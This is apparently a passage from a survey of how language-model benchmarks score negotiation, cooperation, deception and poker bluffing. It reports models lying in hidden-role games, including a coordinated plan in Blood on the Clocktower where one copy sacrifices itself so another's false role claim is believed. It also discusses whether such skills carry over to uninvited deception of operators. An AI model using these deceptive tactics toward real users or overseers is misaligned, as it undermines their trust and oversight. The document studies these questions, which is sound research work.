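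The quality measures all reward good joint outcomes. In the balloon game, for example, the measure is the harmonic mean of the two players' results, each expressed as a percentage of the best that player could have had. If the players reach 90% and 30%, the score is 45%, while 60% each gives 60%. The researchers multiply average quality by the percentage of games that the model played to a proper end, and rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. The scores, averaged over games and languages, were as follows.

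| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.5 | 61.1 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.5 | 61.4 | +29.1 |
| Claude-4 | 86.6 | 62.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-3 80B | 75.0 | 19.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron 9B | 15.2 | 10.8 | +4.4 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 15.1 | 35.7 | −20.6 |

Reasoning nearly quadrupled the cost of running GPT-5. GPT-5-mini got almost the same score for less money, which made it the best value among the commercial models. The Llama comparison is less informative than the others because its "reasoning on" entry is a separate model, which another company made by training Llama on DeepSeek-R1's output.

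The two models gained most from reasoning in different games. In English, GPT-5 improved most in Deal or No Deal, from 32.3 to 87.9. Claude-4 already scored 90.1 in that game without reasoning and improved most in the balloon game, from 26.2 to 83.8. Part of the improvement may come from correct formatting rather than better bargaining. Deal or No Deal gives no second chance to a player that breaks the message format, and the combined score doesn't distinguish a model that formats its claims correctly from one that finds better trades.

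Language affected the scores less than one might expect. GPT-5 with reasoning averaged 95.2 in English, 94.1 in German and 88.1 in Italian. The open-weight models negotiated in German and Italian but reasoned almost entirely in English. In the German games, only 6% of their reasoning messages were in German, compared with 84% of Claude-4's. Anyone reading a model's reasoning to see why it made a concession may therefore have to read it in a different language from the negotiation.

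These results are evidence that GPT-5 can find efficient agreements with a partner that thinks the same way, but not that it drives a hard bargain. When a model plays itself, one copy loses whatever the other gains by being tough. Even in the Deal or No Deal games where each player pursues its own score, the measure is how close the pair came to a deal that neither could improve on without hurting the other. Both one-week deals in the shop example meet that standard, including the one that gives the shop 70%. Testing whether a model can protect its own interests would require other kinds of opponents.

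### Repeated games with two choices

It is much easier to see what a player did and how that affected its score in matrix games, where each player picks one of two options, than in long negotiation transcripts. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 144 such games for ten rounds each. A player's score was its points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4, the best of the five, averaged 0.854. It scored 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.798 in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes.

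These two numbers are only roughly comparable, because the achievable score depends on the payoffs. The individual matches are more informative. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Akata and colleagues studied in detail, two cooperators get 8 points each and two defectors get 5 each. If only one player defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. One of GPT-4's opponents was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected for the rest of the match.

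As a result, GPT-4 scored 0 points in the first round and 10 in each of the others, for a total of 90, while the program scored 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the program straight away, it would have earned 9 × 8 = 72 and the program 82. Forgiveness would have raised the joint total from 100 to 154 but lowered GPT-4's own score, so refusing to forgive was a good strategy under the study's scoring rule. GPT-4 also seems to have understood the situation. When the researchers told it in advance that the program would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in every round, which earns 95. It became more forgiving when they told it that the other player could make mistakes.

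GPT-4's play in the Battle of the Sexes is harder to excuse. If both players choose the same option, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. When GPT-4 played against a program that alternated between the options, it kept choosing its own favourite, so the two matched in only five of the ten rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the program earned 35, whereas each would have earned 85 if they had taken turns.

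GPT-4 could predict the alternation correctly from the fifth round onwards but still didn't act on it. Riemer and colleagues found the same gap between prediction and action in Rock, Paper, Scissors. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, it began to take turns. They then had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without this prompt. The prompt raised people's scores in the Battle of the Sexes but had no clear effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

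The GPT-4 results are too old to be much of a guide to current models, but they still show how the choice of score affects which play looks better. By not taking turns, GPT-4 lowered both its own total and the joint total, so it played badly by either measure. If the benchmark had recorded only who finished with more points, GPT-4 would have won 50 to 35, while taking turns would have earned only a draw.

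A scoring rule can penalize cooperation. *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAMA-Bench, which scores models by how close they come to the equilibrium. In its Public Goods Game, each of ten players has 20 tokens and decides how many to put in a shared pot. The pot doubles, and everyone gets an equal share. A player gets back only a fifth of each token it puts in, so the equilibrium strategy is to contribute nothing. If everyone contributes everything, all ten players end the round with 40 tokens instead of 20, but the benchmark gives them the lowest possible score.

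In a companion game, ten diners split the bill equally and each chooses a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone is better off if all choose the cheap one, but ordering the expensive one is the equilibrium. Asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step raised its score in this game by 78.5 points out of 100, because the reasoning led it to free-ride on the others. The higher score reflects an improvement in finding the selfish optimum, which would be a warning sign to someone who wanted a model for a team that shares expenses.

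### When only the ranking counts

The three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in *MINDGAMES* has five rounds. In each round, the players send messages and then choose separately for each opponent whether to cooperate or defect. Two players who cooperate with each other get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. The match score depends only on rank, with +1 for the highest total and −1 for the rest.

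If players A, B and C all cooperate for four rounds, each earns 6 points a round and enters the last round with 24. The result then depends on their choices in that round.

| Final round | A | B | C | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 30 | 30 | 30 | +1 for all |
| Only A defects, against both | 34 | 27 | 27 | +1 for A, −1 for B and C |
| Everyone defects | 26 | 26 | 26 | +1 for all |

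By defecting, A turns a shared win into a sole win. Its reward is +1 either way, but A still has a reason to defect because it doesn't know what the others will do. Defecting against a player always raises A's total and lowers that player's, so it can never turn a win for A into a loss, and it may prevent a loss if another player also plans to defect. A rating system that treats equal rewards as a draw gives A another reason, since beating two players normally raises a rating more than drawing with them.

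Scores under this rule also don't show whether the players cooperated. All three get +1 whether they defect in every round and finish with 10 points each or cooperate in all five and finish with 30 each. Rewarding the points directly would distinguish these two matches, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to defect, because 34 is still more than 30. The problem can arise wherever organisers turn mixed-motive games into competitive ratings, as the Concordia Contest did.

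Some entrants designed their agents to rank well. *MINDGAMES* reports that the team RLGaming prompted GPT-5 to build trust through early cooperation and defect later. This was a sensible strategy, since the instructions to players state that the highest total wins. The environment treats an unreadable decision as cooperation, so a formatting mistake in the last round could also let a rival win the match.

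Constant defection is less successful. If B and C cooperate with each other and both defect against A, they earn 4 points each per round while A earns 2. RLGaming reported that its fine-tuned agents tended to defect all the time, and its small model won only 1.9% of its 257 games in the final stage. One possible explanation is that pairs of opponents cooperated with each other. The social skill this game rewards is keeping an ally until betrayal earns more points.

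SocialGym's scores for cooperative games have a similar limitation, because He and colleagues report how often each model outscored the others in the same match and count ties as non-wins. A group that cooperates perfectly and shares the proceeds equally would get a win rate of zero. GPT-5-mini's win rate in the suite's Public Goods Game was 69.1%. A player outscores the others in this kind of game by contributing less than they do, so the score is not evidence that the model is cooperative.

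### Accepting less than half

In SocialGym's Bargaining game, two players take turns over ten rounds proposing how to split 10 tokens. If the other player rejects a split, neither gets anything from it, and the player with more tokens at the end wins. Accepting the smaller share therefore earns a player tokens but gives its opponent more. He et al. found that models differed widely in how they responded to offers of fewer than 5 tokens. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of them and won 56% of its games, while GPT-4o rejected 78% and won 76%. Across all ten models, those that accepted more of these offers tended to win less often (rank correlation −0.57).

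For example, a responder who wants to finish ahead does better to reject an offer of 4 tokens out of 10. Accepting gives the responder 4 and the proposer 6, which puts the responder 2 further behind, while rejecting leaves the gap unchanged.

The bribes that stronger models accepted in Sheriff of Nottingham create the same conflict. A sheriff who took a bribe earned 3.96 gold on average, compared with 3.16 for an inspection. The extra 0.8 gold helps the sheriff slightly against the two uninvolved merchants in the four-player game, but the smuggler who gets through gains about 5 gold relative to the sheriff. GPT-5-mini inspected only 20% of the bags that came with a bribe and GPT-4o only 29%, although 85% of such bags contained contraband.

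Whether these choices are poor strategy depends on the player's goal. If the goal is to finish first, accepting 4 tokens out of 10 is a mistake. But in most real negotiations, there is no extra reward for gaining more than the other side. A purchasing agent that turned down a profitable contract because the supplier would profit more would be bad at its job. By that standard, GPT-5-mini's behaviour is the more useful, yet it lowers the model's score on the benchmark.

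Accepting 81% of low offers may be too generous, even for a player who cares only about its own tokens. The game has ten rounds, and rejecting a poor offer early on could persuade the other player to make better ones. The last round is the only one in which such a player should clearly accept any offer above zero, because there are no later offers to influence.

He et al. suggest that models differ in how they weigh absolute gains against relative standing. This fits GPT-5-mini, which took the tokens in Bargaining and usually took the gold in Sheriff. It fits GPT-4o less well, because that model turned down most low offers in Bargaining, as if rank mattered, but let most bribed bags through in Sheriff, as if only gold mattered. GPT-4o may have rejected the low offers because they looked unfair, without calculating how accepting them would affect its chances of winning.

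A designer could test these explanations by running Bargaining twice with the same models, telling the players to finish ahead of their opponent in one version and to collect as many tokens as possible in the other. If accepting a final offer of 4 tokens would cost a strategic player the lead, it should reject the offer in the first version and accept it in the second. A player that gives the same answer in both versions is following a habit, even if it wins one of them.

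## Scoring deception and its detection in hidden-role games

A negotiator can often get a good deal without lying, but in a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, one side has little chance of winning unless it misleads the other. The other side has to work out who is misleading it. A model can be good at deceiving and bad at detecting deception, or the reverse, so a benchmark needs a score for each. Its designers also need to know how often each side would win if no player had any skill.

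### Rules and baseline win rates

Werewolf and Mafia are essentially the same game. The environment secretly gives each player a role. The werewolves learn who their partners are, while the villagers know only their own roles. Each night, the werewolves kill a villager. Each day, the survivors talk and then vote to eliminate a player. The villagers win by eliminating every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the surviving players. Most versions also give some villagers powers. The Seer learns one player's role each night, and the Doctor can protect someone from the werewolves.

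The number of players in each role favours one side from the start. Suppose nobody has special powers and the village eliminates a random player each day. Let *V*(*w*, *v*) be the villagers' chance of winning at the start of a day with *w* werewolves and *v* villagers. The vote hits a werewolf with probability *w*/(*w* + *v*), and a villager dies the following night, so

*V*(*w*, *v*) = [*w*/(*w* + *v*)] *V*(*w* − 1, *v* − 1) + [*v*/(*w* + *v*)] *V*(*w*, *v* − 2).

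*V* is 1 when no werewolves are left and 0 when they are at least as numerous as the villagers. For games that begin with a night, the villagers' chances are:

| Players | One werewolf | Two werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 13% |
| 7 | 38% | 8% |
| 8 | 54% | 23% |
| 9 | 45% | 16% |
| 10 | 59% | 30% |

Adding a villager to a six-player game lowers the village's chance of winning, because it adds a suspect without adding a voting day.

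Win rates also depend on details of the rules. Foaster, a French startup, has a Werewolf benchmark with two werewolves and four villagers, including a Witch who can save one victim. Foaster describes the werewolves' winning condition inconsistently, in one place as equalling the villagers in number and in another as outnumbering them. If the Witch saves the first victim and the daily eliminations are random, the villagers win 8% of games under the first rule and 38% under the second.

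Random elimination is also a generous baseline because it assumes the village always agrees on someone to eliminate. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) simulated an eight-player game with two werewolves in which players exchanged no information, and the villagers won only 1.2% of 100,000 games, probably because the rules require a majority to eliminate anyone and uncoordinated votes rarely produce one. When the simulated Seer announced every werewolf it found and everyone believed it, the villagers won every game.

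Games among language models fall between these extremes. Bailis and colleagues had six models play against themselves, five games each. All but GPT-3.5 won two or three of their five games as villagers. The researchers took this 40% to 60% win rate as a sign that the game was balanced, though it is based on only five games per model.

Villagers can also improve their odds without detecting lies. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyses The Traitors, a television show with similar rules. The uninformed players start with no evidence, so random voting would be optimal, except that the traitors can coordinate their votes and hide them among the random ones. The paper proposes that everyone vote in a cyclic order, for example for the person on their left, so that a traitor who votes differently stands out. A team of models that adopted this rule could win more often without getting better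 at detecting deception.

### Separate scores for the two sides

Foaster tested seven models in a round-robin, with ten matches for each pair, for a total of 210 games according to The Decoder, a technology news site. GPT-5 came first overall. Foaster rates each model separately as a werewolf and as a villager. In its published ratings, which include models added later, Kimi K2 scores 1168 as a werewolf and 1091 as a villager, while Grok 4 scores 1134 and 1312. A combined rating would put Grok 4 ahead and hide Kimi K2's higher rating as a werewolf.

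Each model plays only about 30 games per role, so chance could easily move a 50% win rate by 18 percentage points in either direction. The 34-point rating difference between Kimi K2 and Grok 4 as werewolves is therefore close to meaningless, but chance is a less likely explanation for their 221-point difference as villagers.

SocialGym's ratings also differ by role. In The Resistance, He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was the best of ten models at playing the honest majority (1296) but ranked near the middle as a Spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B was about as good a Spy (1050) but by far the worst member of the majority (603). The researchers also calculated the gap between the two sides when every player moves at random, so readers can account for any advantage the game gives one side.

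That bias changes with the players. The werewolves won 37% of the time when GPT-5-mini played Werewolf against itself, but 56% in matches between different models, many of them much weaker. Other models' werewolf scores are therefore a better baseline for a model's werewolf score than 50% is.

Kaggle's leaderboard doesn't score deception and detection separately. The version Kelly presented in February 2026 gives each model a single "equilibrium" rating, and Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash hold the top two places. Kelly says the game tests both how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives, while Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) stresses communication, teamwork and deduction. A high combined rating could reflect any of these skills, so it doesn't show that the Gemini models are especially good liars.

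Several researchers think language models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. *WOLF*, a Werewolf benchmark that measures the two separately, starts from this premise. In the MindGames competition, one team raised its win rate as villagers in Secret Mafia from 16% to 60%, while its win rate as Mafia stayed between 88% and 96%. *MINDGAMES* concludes that the informed roles seem easier for language models.

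Secret Mafia has six players and begins with a night. If two of the players are Mafia, random eliminations would give the villagers 13% of the wins and the Mafia 87%. Both of the team's starting figures are therefore close to what players with no social skill would achieve, although the game's Doctor and Detective should help the villagers somewhat. The rise to 60% is more informative, but half of the final-stage matches contained at least one error.

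### Votes and leaked secrets

Votes are easy to score because the environment records everyone's role. He et al. counted how often players in the uninformed majority voted for a real opponent. In Undercover, the two sides receive different secret words, and nobody is told which side they are on. In Spyfall, everyone except the Spy knows a location. The Resistance has no vote against a named player, so He et al. instead measured the share of proposed mission teams that contained no Spy.

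| Game | Random choice | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemma3-27B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 39–43% | 77% | 76% | 65% | 16% |
| Undercover | 33–44% | 99% | 88% | 75% | 38% |
| Spyfall | 36–39% | 60% | 64% | 51% | 31% |
| Chameleon | 25% | 82% | 57% | 37% | 20% |
| Insider | 25% | 27% | 48% | 19% | 75% |
| The Resistance | 18–26% | 57% | 54% | 20% | 19% |

Of the ten models, only GPT-4o reliably beat random choice in all six games. Qwen3-1.7B did worse than random in Werewolf, partly because the researchers counted votes for dead players as errors. Its 75% in Insider resulted from the poor questions described earlier.

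An accurate vote isn't always evidence of lie detection, because the Seer may already know who the werewolves are. When He and colleagues removed the discussion from Werewolf, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, while the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as random voting. A measure of lie detection should therefore leave out the Seer's votes.

The werewolves' own votes are harder to interpret, because a vote against a partner can be a mistake or a deliberate tactic. Qwen3-1.7B cast 36% of its werewolf votes against its living partner, probably out of confusion, while GPT-5-mini never did this. But Foaster describes a later version of Kimi K2 that deliberately joined votes against its partner to win the villagers' trust.

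The game Chameleon can be used to score how well models keep a secret. Every player except the Chameleon knows a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue meant to show the others that they know the word without revealing it. The players then discuss the clues and vote on who the Chameleon is. If they catch the Chameleon, it can still try to guess the word. Qwen3-1.7B gave the secret word itself as its clue in every game. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never did, but GPT-5-mini said the word during the discussion in 70% of its games, and GPT-4o did so in 96%.

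In one match, GPT-5-mini's players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained, where the Chameleon could read it, that these all pointed to rugby. Caught Chameleons guessed the secret word in 63% of the games in which someone had named it and in 15% of the others.

The leaking looks like a failure to keep track of who is listening, but the prompt may have contributed to it. The rules listed the Chameleon among the participants in the discussion but didn't warn the other players that it would read their messages. Rerunning the game with a one-sentence warning in the prompt would show how much of the leaking comes from that omission.

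### Consistent stories and human strategy

A good liar also has to tell a story that fits what its pretended role could know. In one of Foaster's games, nobody had died overnight, and a werewolf played by Kimi K2 asked why the werewolves had chosen Alice. Only the werewolves and the Witch could have known Alice was the target. When the others challenged it, the model claimed to be the Witch and to have saved Alice. The claim protected it for a while, but the real Witch eventually used a poison potion to end the deception.

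Foaster records each player's private reasoning alongside its public messages. In this case, the model had written that nobody could immediately disprove the claim. Such records can help distinguish a planned lie from a slip, if the reasoning reflects how the model chose its words. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025), a thesis on the game Secret Hitler, also goes beyond counting wins by measuring how accurately players identify each other's roles.

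Another approach is to compare models with skilled people. In *Beyond Survival*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that win rates are misleading because a poor player can win with strong teammates. Their dataset, WereBench, covers more than 80 games and 48 players from the televised Werewolf series Panda Kill. At key moments, a model sees the public record and chooses among nine descriptions of what the most valuable player might do next, one of which describes what that player really did. In separate tests, the model names the likely members of the opposing side and casts a vote, which the researchers compare with the player's own.

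Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the multiple-choice questions, with 72% correct, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (61%) and GPT-5 (60%). Guessing would give 11%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed most often with the experts' votes (78%), and GPT-5 was best at identifying opponents (62%). Most of these models are at least a year old.

Gemini's lead on the questions may be inflated, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and the wrong answers, and it may find its own wrong answers easier to recognise. Only one expert's choice counts as correct, although another move might have worked equally well. The models are also given only public information, so they can't be expected to match votes that a Seer or a werewolf based on private knowledge.

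Another experiment in the study comes closer to measuring resistance to manipulation. The researchers replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, keeping the public evidence the same. This improved the voting and identification scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 by about 7%, but GPT-5's by only about 1%. Gemini and DeepSeek may have been more easily swayed by how the players spoke, although summaries also make the evidence easier to find.

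### Rule-based measures and model judges

Votes and leaked words are easy to count, and the counts are repeatable and need only a little human checking. He and colleagues read 40 of the Chameleon games in which their program had found a leak and agreed that the players had stated or confirmed the word in 36 of them.

A language model can help where simple matching fails, especially if the question is narrow. In two games without hidden roles, He and colleagues checked whether players kept promises to spare an ally or vote for a named target. They identified the promises using two language models and a program that searched for fixed sentence patterns. The resulting rates of kept promises were within two percentage points of each other.

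Asking a model to judge overall social skill is riskier. In a study by He and colleagues, a model read every match and scored the players on seven scales. The player with the better result also received the better score in 92.5% of comparisons. But the transcripts included the outcome, so the judge could reward players for having won. Agreement fell to 81.0% without the scale for goal achievement, and the judge still knew who had won.

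*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compares how well GPT-4o and people deceive in the game Mafia by having another model guess who the Mafia members are. The researchers collected 35 games between copies of GPT-4o and 28 games that crowdworkers had played. GPT-4 Turbo read each transcript up to a given day, with the roles removed, and named two suspects. At least one suspect was a Mafia member in 52% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 59% of the human ones, compared with 38% and 40% for random guesses. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o deceives more effectively than people do.

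The evidence for this is weak. The difference is about six percentage points, and its standard error would be about seven even if all the transcripts were independent, which they aren't, because each game contributes several. On the fourth day, the detector instead did better on the GPT-4o games, although there were only nine of those and eight human games.

The transcripts also differ in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged 6, with totals of roughly 29,500 and 430 words per game. Kao and colleagues reply that long transcripts didn't overwhelm the detector, because it became more accurate as it received more days of play. That reasonably answers the objection about length, but the styles differ so much that the detector may be doing two different tasks.

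More fundamentally, the detector can fail for reasons unrelated to the Mafia's lies, because honest players who behave suspiciously make the Mafia harder to find. Kao and colleagues also treat everything a Mafia member says as a lie, although a good liar mostly tells the truth. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of Werewolf games in Chinese, warns that earlier research on human deception suggests signs to look for but doesn't establish that those signs measure deception by language models.

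### Blood on the Clocktower

The tests so far mostly used models from 2024 and 2025. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) tested newer ones on Blood on the Clocktower, a more elaborate relative of Werewolf. The evil team consists of the Demon, who kills at night, and its minions, and they all know who their teammates are. The good team wins only by executing the Demon. Every player has a role with its own power or handicap. Many good players receive private clues, but the evil team or the game's own rules can make those clues false.

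Patel spent about $20,000 on the project and ran 386 games. In each, copies of one model filled the good team and copies of another filled the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, with a rating about 430 points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. That gap corresponds to winning about 92% of their games. The ratings combine play on both teams, so they don't show whether the newer model improved more at deception or at detecting it.

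The models' lying has become sophisticated. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, a player named Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives a clue about who is evil. Alex, one of the minions, was the Baron, whose power didn't depend on his survival. In a private message, Alex suggested that Harper accuse him and explained, "I'm expendable, especially if an Undertaker can see Baron and bolster Harper."

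Harper made the accusation, and the town executed Alex. The Undertaker, a good player who learns the true role of whoever the town executes, then announced that Alex had been the Baron. The good players concluded that Harper really was the Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing until the evil team won.

The plan worked because Alex predicted what the Undertaker would learn, that the Undertaker would report it, and what the others would wrongly infer from it. Almost everything the good players heard was true, including the Undertaker's report of Alex's evil role. The central lie was Harper's claim about her own role. A judge that counted false statements would find few, and the good team would get credit on a measure of voting accuracy for executing a real opponent. Win rates have many faults as a measure of deception, but they reflect the success of a scheme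 like this one.

Patel chose this game because the play impressed him. It shows what GPT-6 Astra can do, but not how often it does it.

### Teams made of copies

Patel, Foaster, and He and colleagues all filled each team with copies of a single model. This makes it easy to attribute a team's result to that model, but leaves some important abilities untested.

In the final match-up of Werewolf Arena, between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Bailis and colleagues noticed that each model seemed able to recognise the other team's players by their writing style. GPT-4's werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round and Gemini's spoke 1.75 times, and Gemini's villagers found GPT-4's wordy style suspicious. A villager could therefore find the two werewolves by noticing that they write differently from everyone else, without detecting a lie.

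Copies of the same model may also find it unusually easy to cooperate. The plan to sacrifice Alex needed a partner that understood it and went along, and two copies of GPT-6 Astra probably reason about such a plan in similar ways. These games don't show whether Astra could carry out such a plan with a different model or a person. Similarity can also raise suspicion. In one of Foaster's games, two werewolves played by GPT-OSS defended themselves in nearly identical words, and a villager pointed out that they seemed to be reading the same script.

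Mixed teams would test cooperation between different models and make style a less reliable clue, but working out each model's contribution would take many more games. An easier check would be to have another model rewrite all messages in one neutral style, much as Song and colleagues did with their transcripts, and see whether the ranking changes.

### Inability and unwillingness to lie

A low score as a werewolf isn't good evidence that a model lacks the ability to deceive, because the model may just be reluctant to lie. Several MindGames teams reported that their models hesitated to lie outright as Mafia. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to training on human feedback, which rewards truthful answers.

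Scores can also change a great deal with the prompt. He and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play ten games of Werewolf against itself, read the transcripts and write strategic advice. When the werewolves received this advice, their win rate against an unassisted copy of the same model rose from 37% to 67%. When they instead received advice that the model had written from the rules alone and then revised, they won only 18% of games. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from 60 games, but the range is much too wide to be due to chance. The benchmark's original score of 37%, measured without advice, therefore understates how well GPT-5-mini can play as a werewolf.

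The experiment doesn't settle whether the helpful advice made the model more willing to deceive or just better at it. A designer could separate the two by testing one prompt that says only that lying is allowed and expected, and a second that adds tactics. If the first prompt alone raised the win rate, reluctance to lie was part of the problem. The model's private reasoning can also help show whether it considered a false claim and decided against it or never thought of making one.

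### Permitted lies and ordinary honesty

People disagree about whether lying in these games is evidence of how honest a model is elsewhere. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained models to play Werewolf, compares such lies to bluffing in poker and calls them "fundamentally different from real-world deception". There is a good case for this view, because every player knows that some players will lie and has agreed to it. We don't think less of an honest person for being good at poker, and a model that refuses to bluff has failed to do what its user asked. By the same reasoning, a model that is reluctant to lie as a werewolf may still lie to its users.

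The opposing case rests on ability, because the skills that won the game for Harper, such as keeping up a false identity, predicting what others will learn and using true facts to support a false belief, would be just as useful outside it. The Clocktower games make it hard to doubt that the best models are capable of sustained, coordinated deception, though one could perhaps have doubted it before 2026. He and colleagues warn that people could misuse these skills if they transfer, and even *Multi-agent KTO* says that developers should confine them to games. That paper doesn't show that training a model to bluff leaves its behaviour elsewhere unchanged.

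A successful bluff is strong evidence that a model can deceive, but very weak evidence that it will do so when nobody has invited it to. Testing for uninvited deception requires a situation in which the rules don't excuse the lie. For example, the operator could pause a game of Werewolf and ask a model playing a werewolf what its role is, on a channel that the other players can't see. The rules allow the model to lie to the villagers but not to the operator, so a deliberately false answer would be evidence of dishonesty in a way that bluffing isn't.

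## Scoring poker

A poker player bluffs by betting on a weak hand as if it were strong, hoping the opponent gives up. Nobody can calculate how much a werewolf should lie in conversation, but in the smallest versions of poker the right amount of bluffing can be calculated exactly. That calculation gives benchmark designers a standard to compare players with, but it also weakens the link between good bluffing and social reasoning. Luck also affects poker results so much that many published rankings have little value.

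### Bluffing in Kuhn poker

The mathematician Harold Kuhn described a tiny form of poker in 1950. The deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and take one card. The first player can bet another chip or check (pass without betting). After a bet, the second player either calls, by matching the bet, or folds and gives up the pot. After a check, the second player can also check or can bet, and the first player then calls or folds if there was a bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

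Betting with the jack is a bluff, since it can only win if the other player folds. Suppose the second player has the queen and faces a bet. The bettor must have the jack or the king. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against the jack and loses 2 against the king. If a fraction *f* of the bets are bluffs, calling and folding are equally good when

2*f* − 2(1 − *f*) = −1,

which gives *f* = ¼. If bluffs are rarer than this, the queen should always fold, and the bettor could profit by bluffing more. If they are more common, the queen should always call, and the bettor should bluff less. So at equilibrium there is one bluff for every three bets with the king. If players had to bet 2 chips instead of 1, the equation would be 3*f* − 3(1 − *f*) = −1, and a third of the bets would be bluffs. The payoffs alone determine these frequencies.

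The same kind of calculation gives the complete equilibrium. The first player can bet with the jack with any probability *a* from 0 to ⅓.

| Card | First player opens | First player checks, then faces a bet | Second player after a check | Second player after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability *a* | Folds | Bets with probability ⅓ | Folds |
| Queen | Checks | Calls with probability *a* + ⅓ | Checks | Calls with probability ⅓ |
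| King | Bets with probability 3*a* | Calls | Bets | Calls |

When both players follow this table, the first player averages −1 chip with the jack, −⅓ with the queen and +7/6 with the king. The three cards are equally likely, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because they have to act first.

A bluff with the jack loses one chip on average, the same as checking. The player bluffs because otherwise an opponent holding the queen would never call when the player bets with the king.

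### Why bluffing well is weak evidence of theory of mind

A player can follow this table using only a die, without thinking about the opponent. For example, a second player holding the jack would roll the die after a check and bet if it shows a 1 or a 2.

In Texas Hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and players bet as five shared cards are revealed in stages. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) reported in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* that they had essentially solved the two-player version with fixed bet sizes. Programs called solvers search for an equilibrium by calculating which betting frequencies leave an opponent nothing to exploit. They also estimate the probabilities of the cards the opponent might hold. Poker researchers call these estimates "beliefs", but they don't describe what the opponent thinks or wants.

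Language models don't play by running a solver, so a model that bluffs well might be reasoning about its opponent. It might also be recalling poker strategy, which is widely available online, and poker results can't be used to tell which. The results would be better evidence of theory of mind if a model adapted its play to different opponents and won more by doing so.

### How luck hides skill

Poker players measure results in big blinds per hundred hands, or bb/100. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start each hand, so players can use this unit to compare results at different stakes. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues say in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) that strong professionals win about 5 bb/100.

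That edge is tiny compared with the swings in a single hand. Suppose that the result of a hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds. After *n* hands, the 95% margin of error on the average, in bb/100, is

1.96 × 100 × 10 / √*n*.

A margin of 5 bb/100 requires √*n* to be 392, so *n* is about 154,000 hands. Even then, a player with a true edge of 5 bb/100 would have only about an even chance of a result clearly above zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 314,000 hands. A method that cut the variance tenfold would reduce the hands needed to about 15,400 and 31,400.

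In 2015, Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 bb/100, which professionals consider a huge margin, but the university called the match a statistical tie. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) places the result on the edge of statistical significance. In the paper's simulations of no-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount up to all their chips, the standard deviation was about 13 big blinds a hand. Over 80,000 hands, that gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 bb/100, almost exactly the size of Claudico's loss.

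### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

Burch and colleagues introduced AIVAT, which estimates how much of a player's result in each hand came from luck and subtracts that amount. It requires knowing exactly how one of the players chooses its moves, which is possible when a language model plays against a program.

Suppose a model plays a hand of Kuhn poker against a program. The model gets the queen, goes first and checks. The program bets, the model calls, and the program turns over the jack. The model wins 2 chips, partly through luck.

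AIVAT first averages over the cards the program could have held. The program always bets with the king in this position but bets with the jack only a third of the time, so its bet came from the king with probability ¾. Averaged over both cards, calling is worth ¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−2) = −1. AIVAT uses this value in place of the 2 chips the model actually won.

The next correction is for the program's decision to bet, which lowered the queen's average value from −⅓ to −1. The model was unlucky by ⅔ of a chip, so AIVAT adds this back. The last correction is for the deal. The queen is worth −⅓ and the average card −1/18, so the model was unlucky by another 5/18 of a chip.

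| Step | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chips won | | +2 |
| Average over the program's possible cards | −3 | −1 |
| Correct for the program's bet | +⅔ | −⅓ |
| Correct for the card dealt | +5/18 | −1/18 |

The final score is exactly the value of the game for a player who makes no mistakes. If the model had called with the jack, it would have lost 2 chips rather than the 1 lost by folding. The same steps would have removed all the luck but kept the extra one-chip loss, giving a score of −1/18 − 1.

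In a real game, nobody knows the exact value of each position, so AIVAT uses estimates. It stays unbiased even when they are poor, because each correction has the form

(average estimated value over all possible events) − (estimated value after the event that happened),

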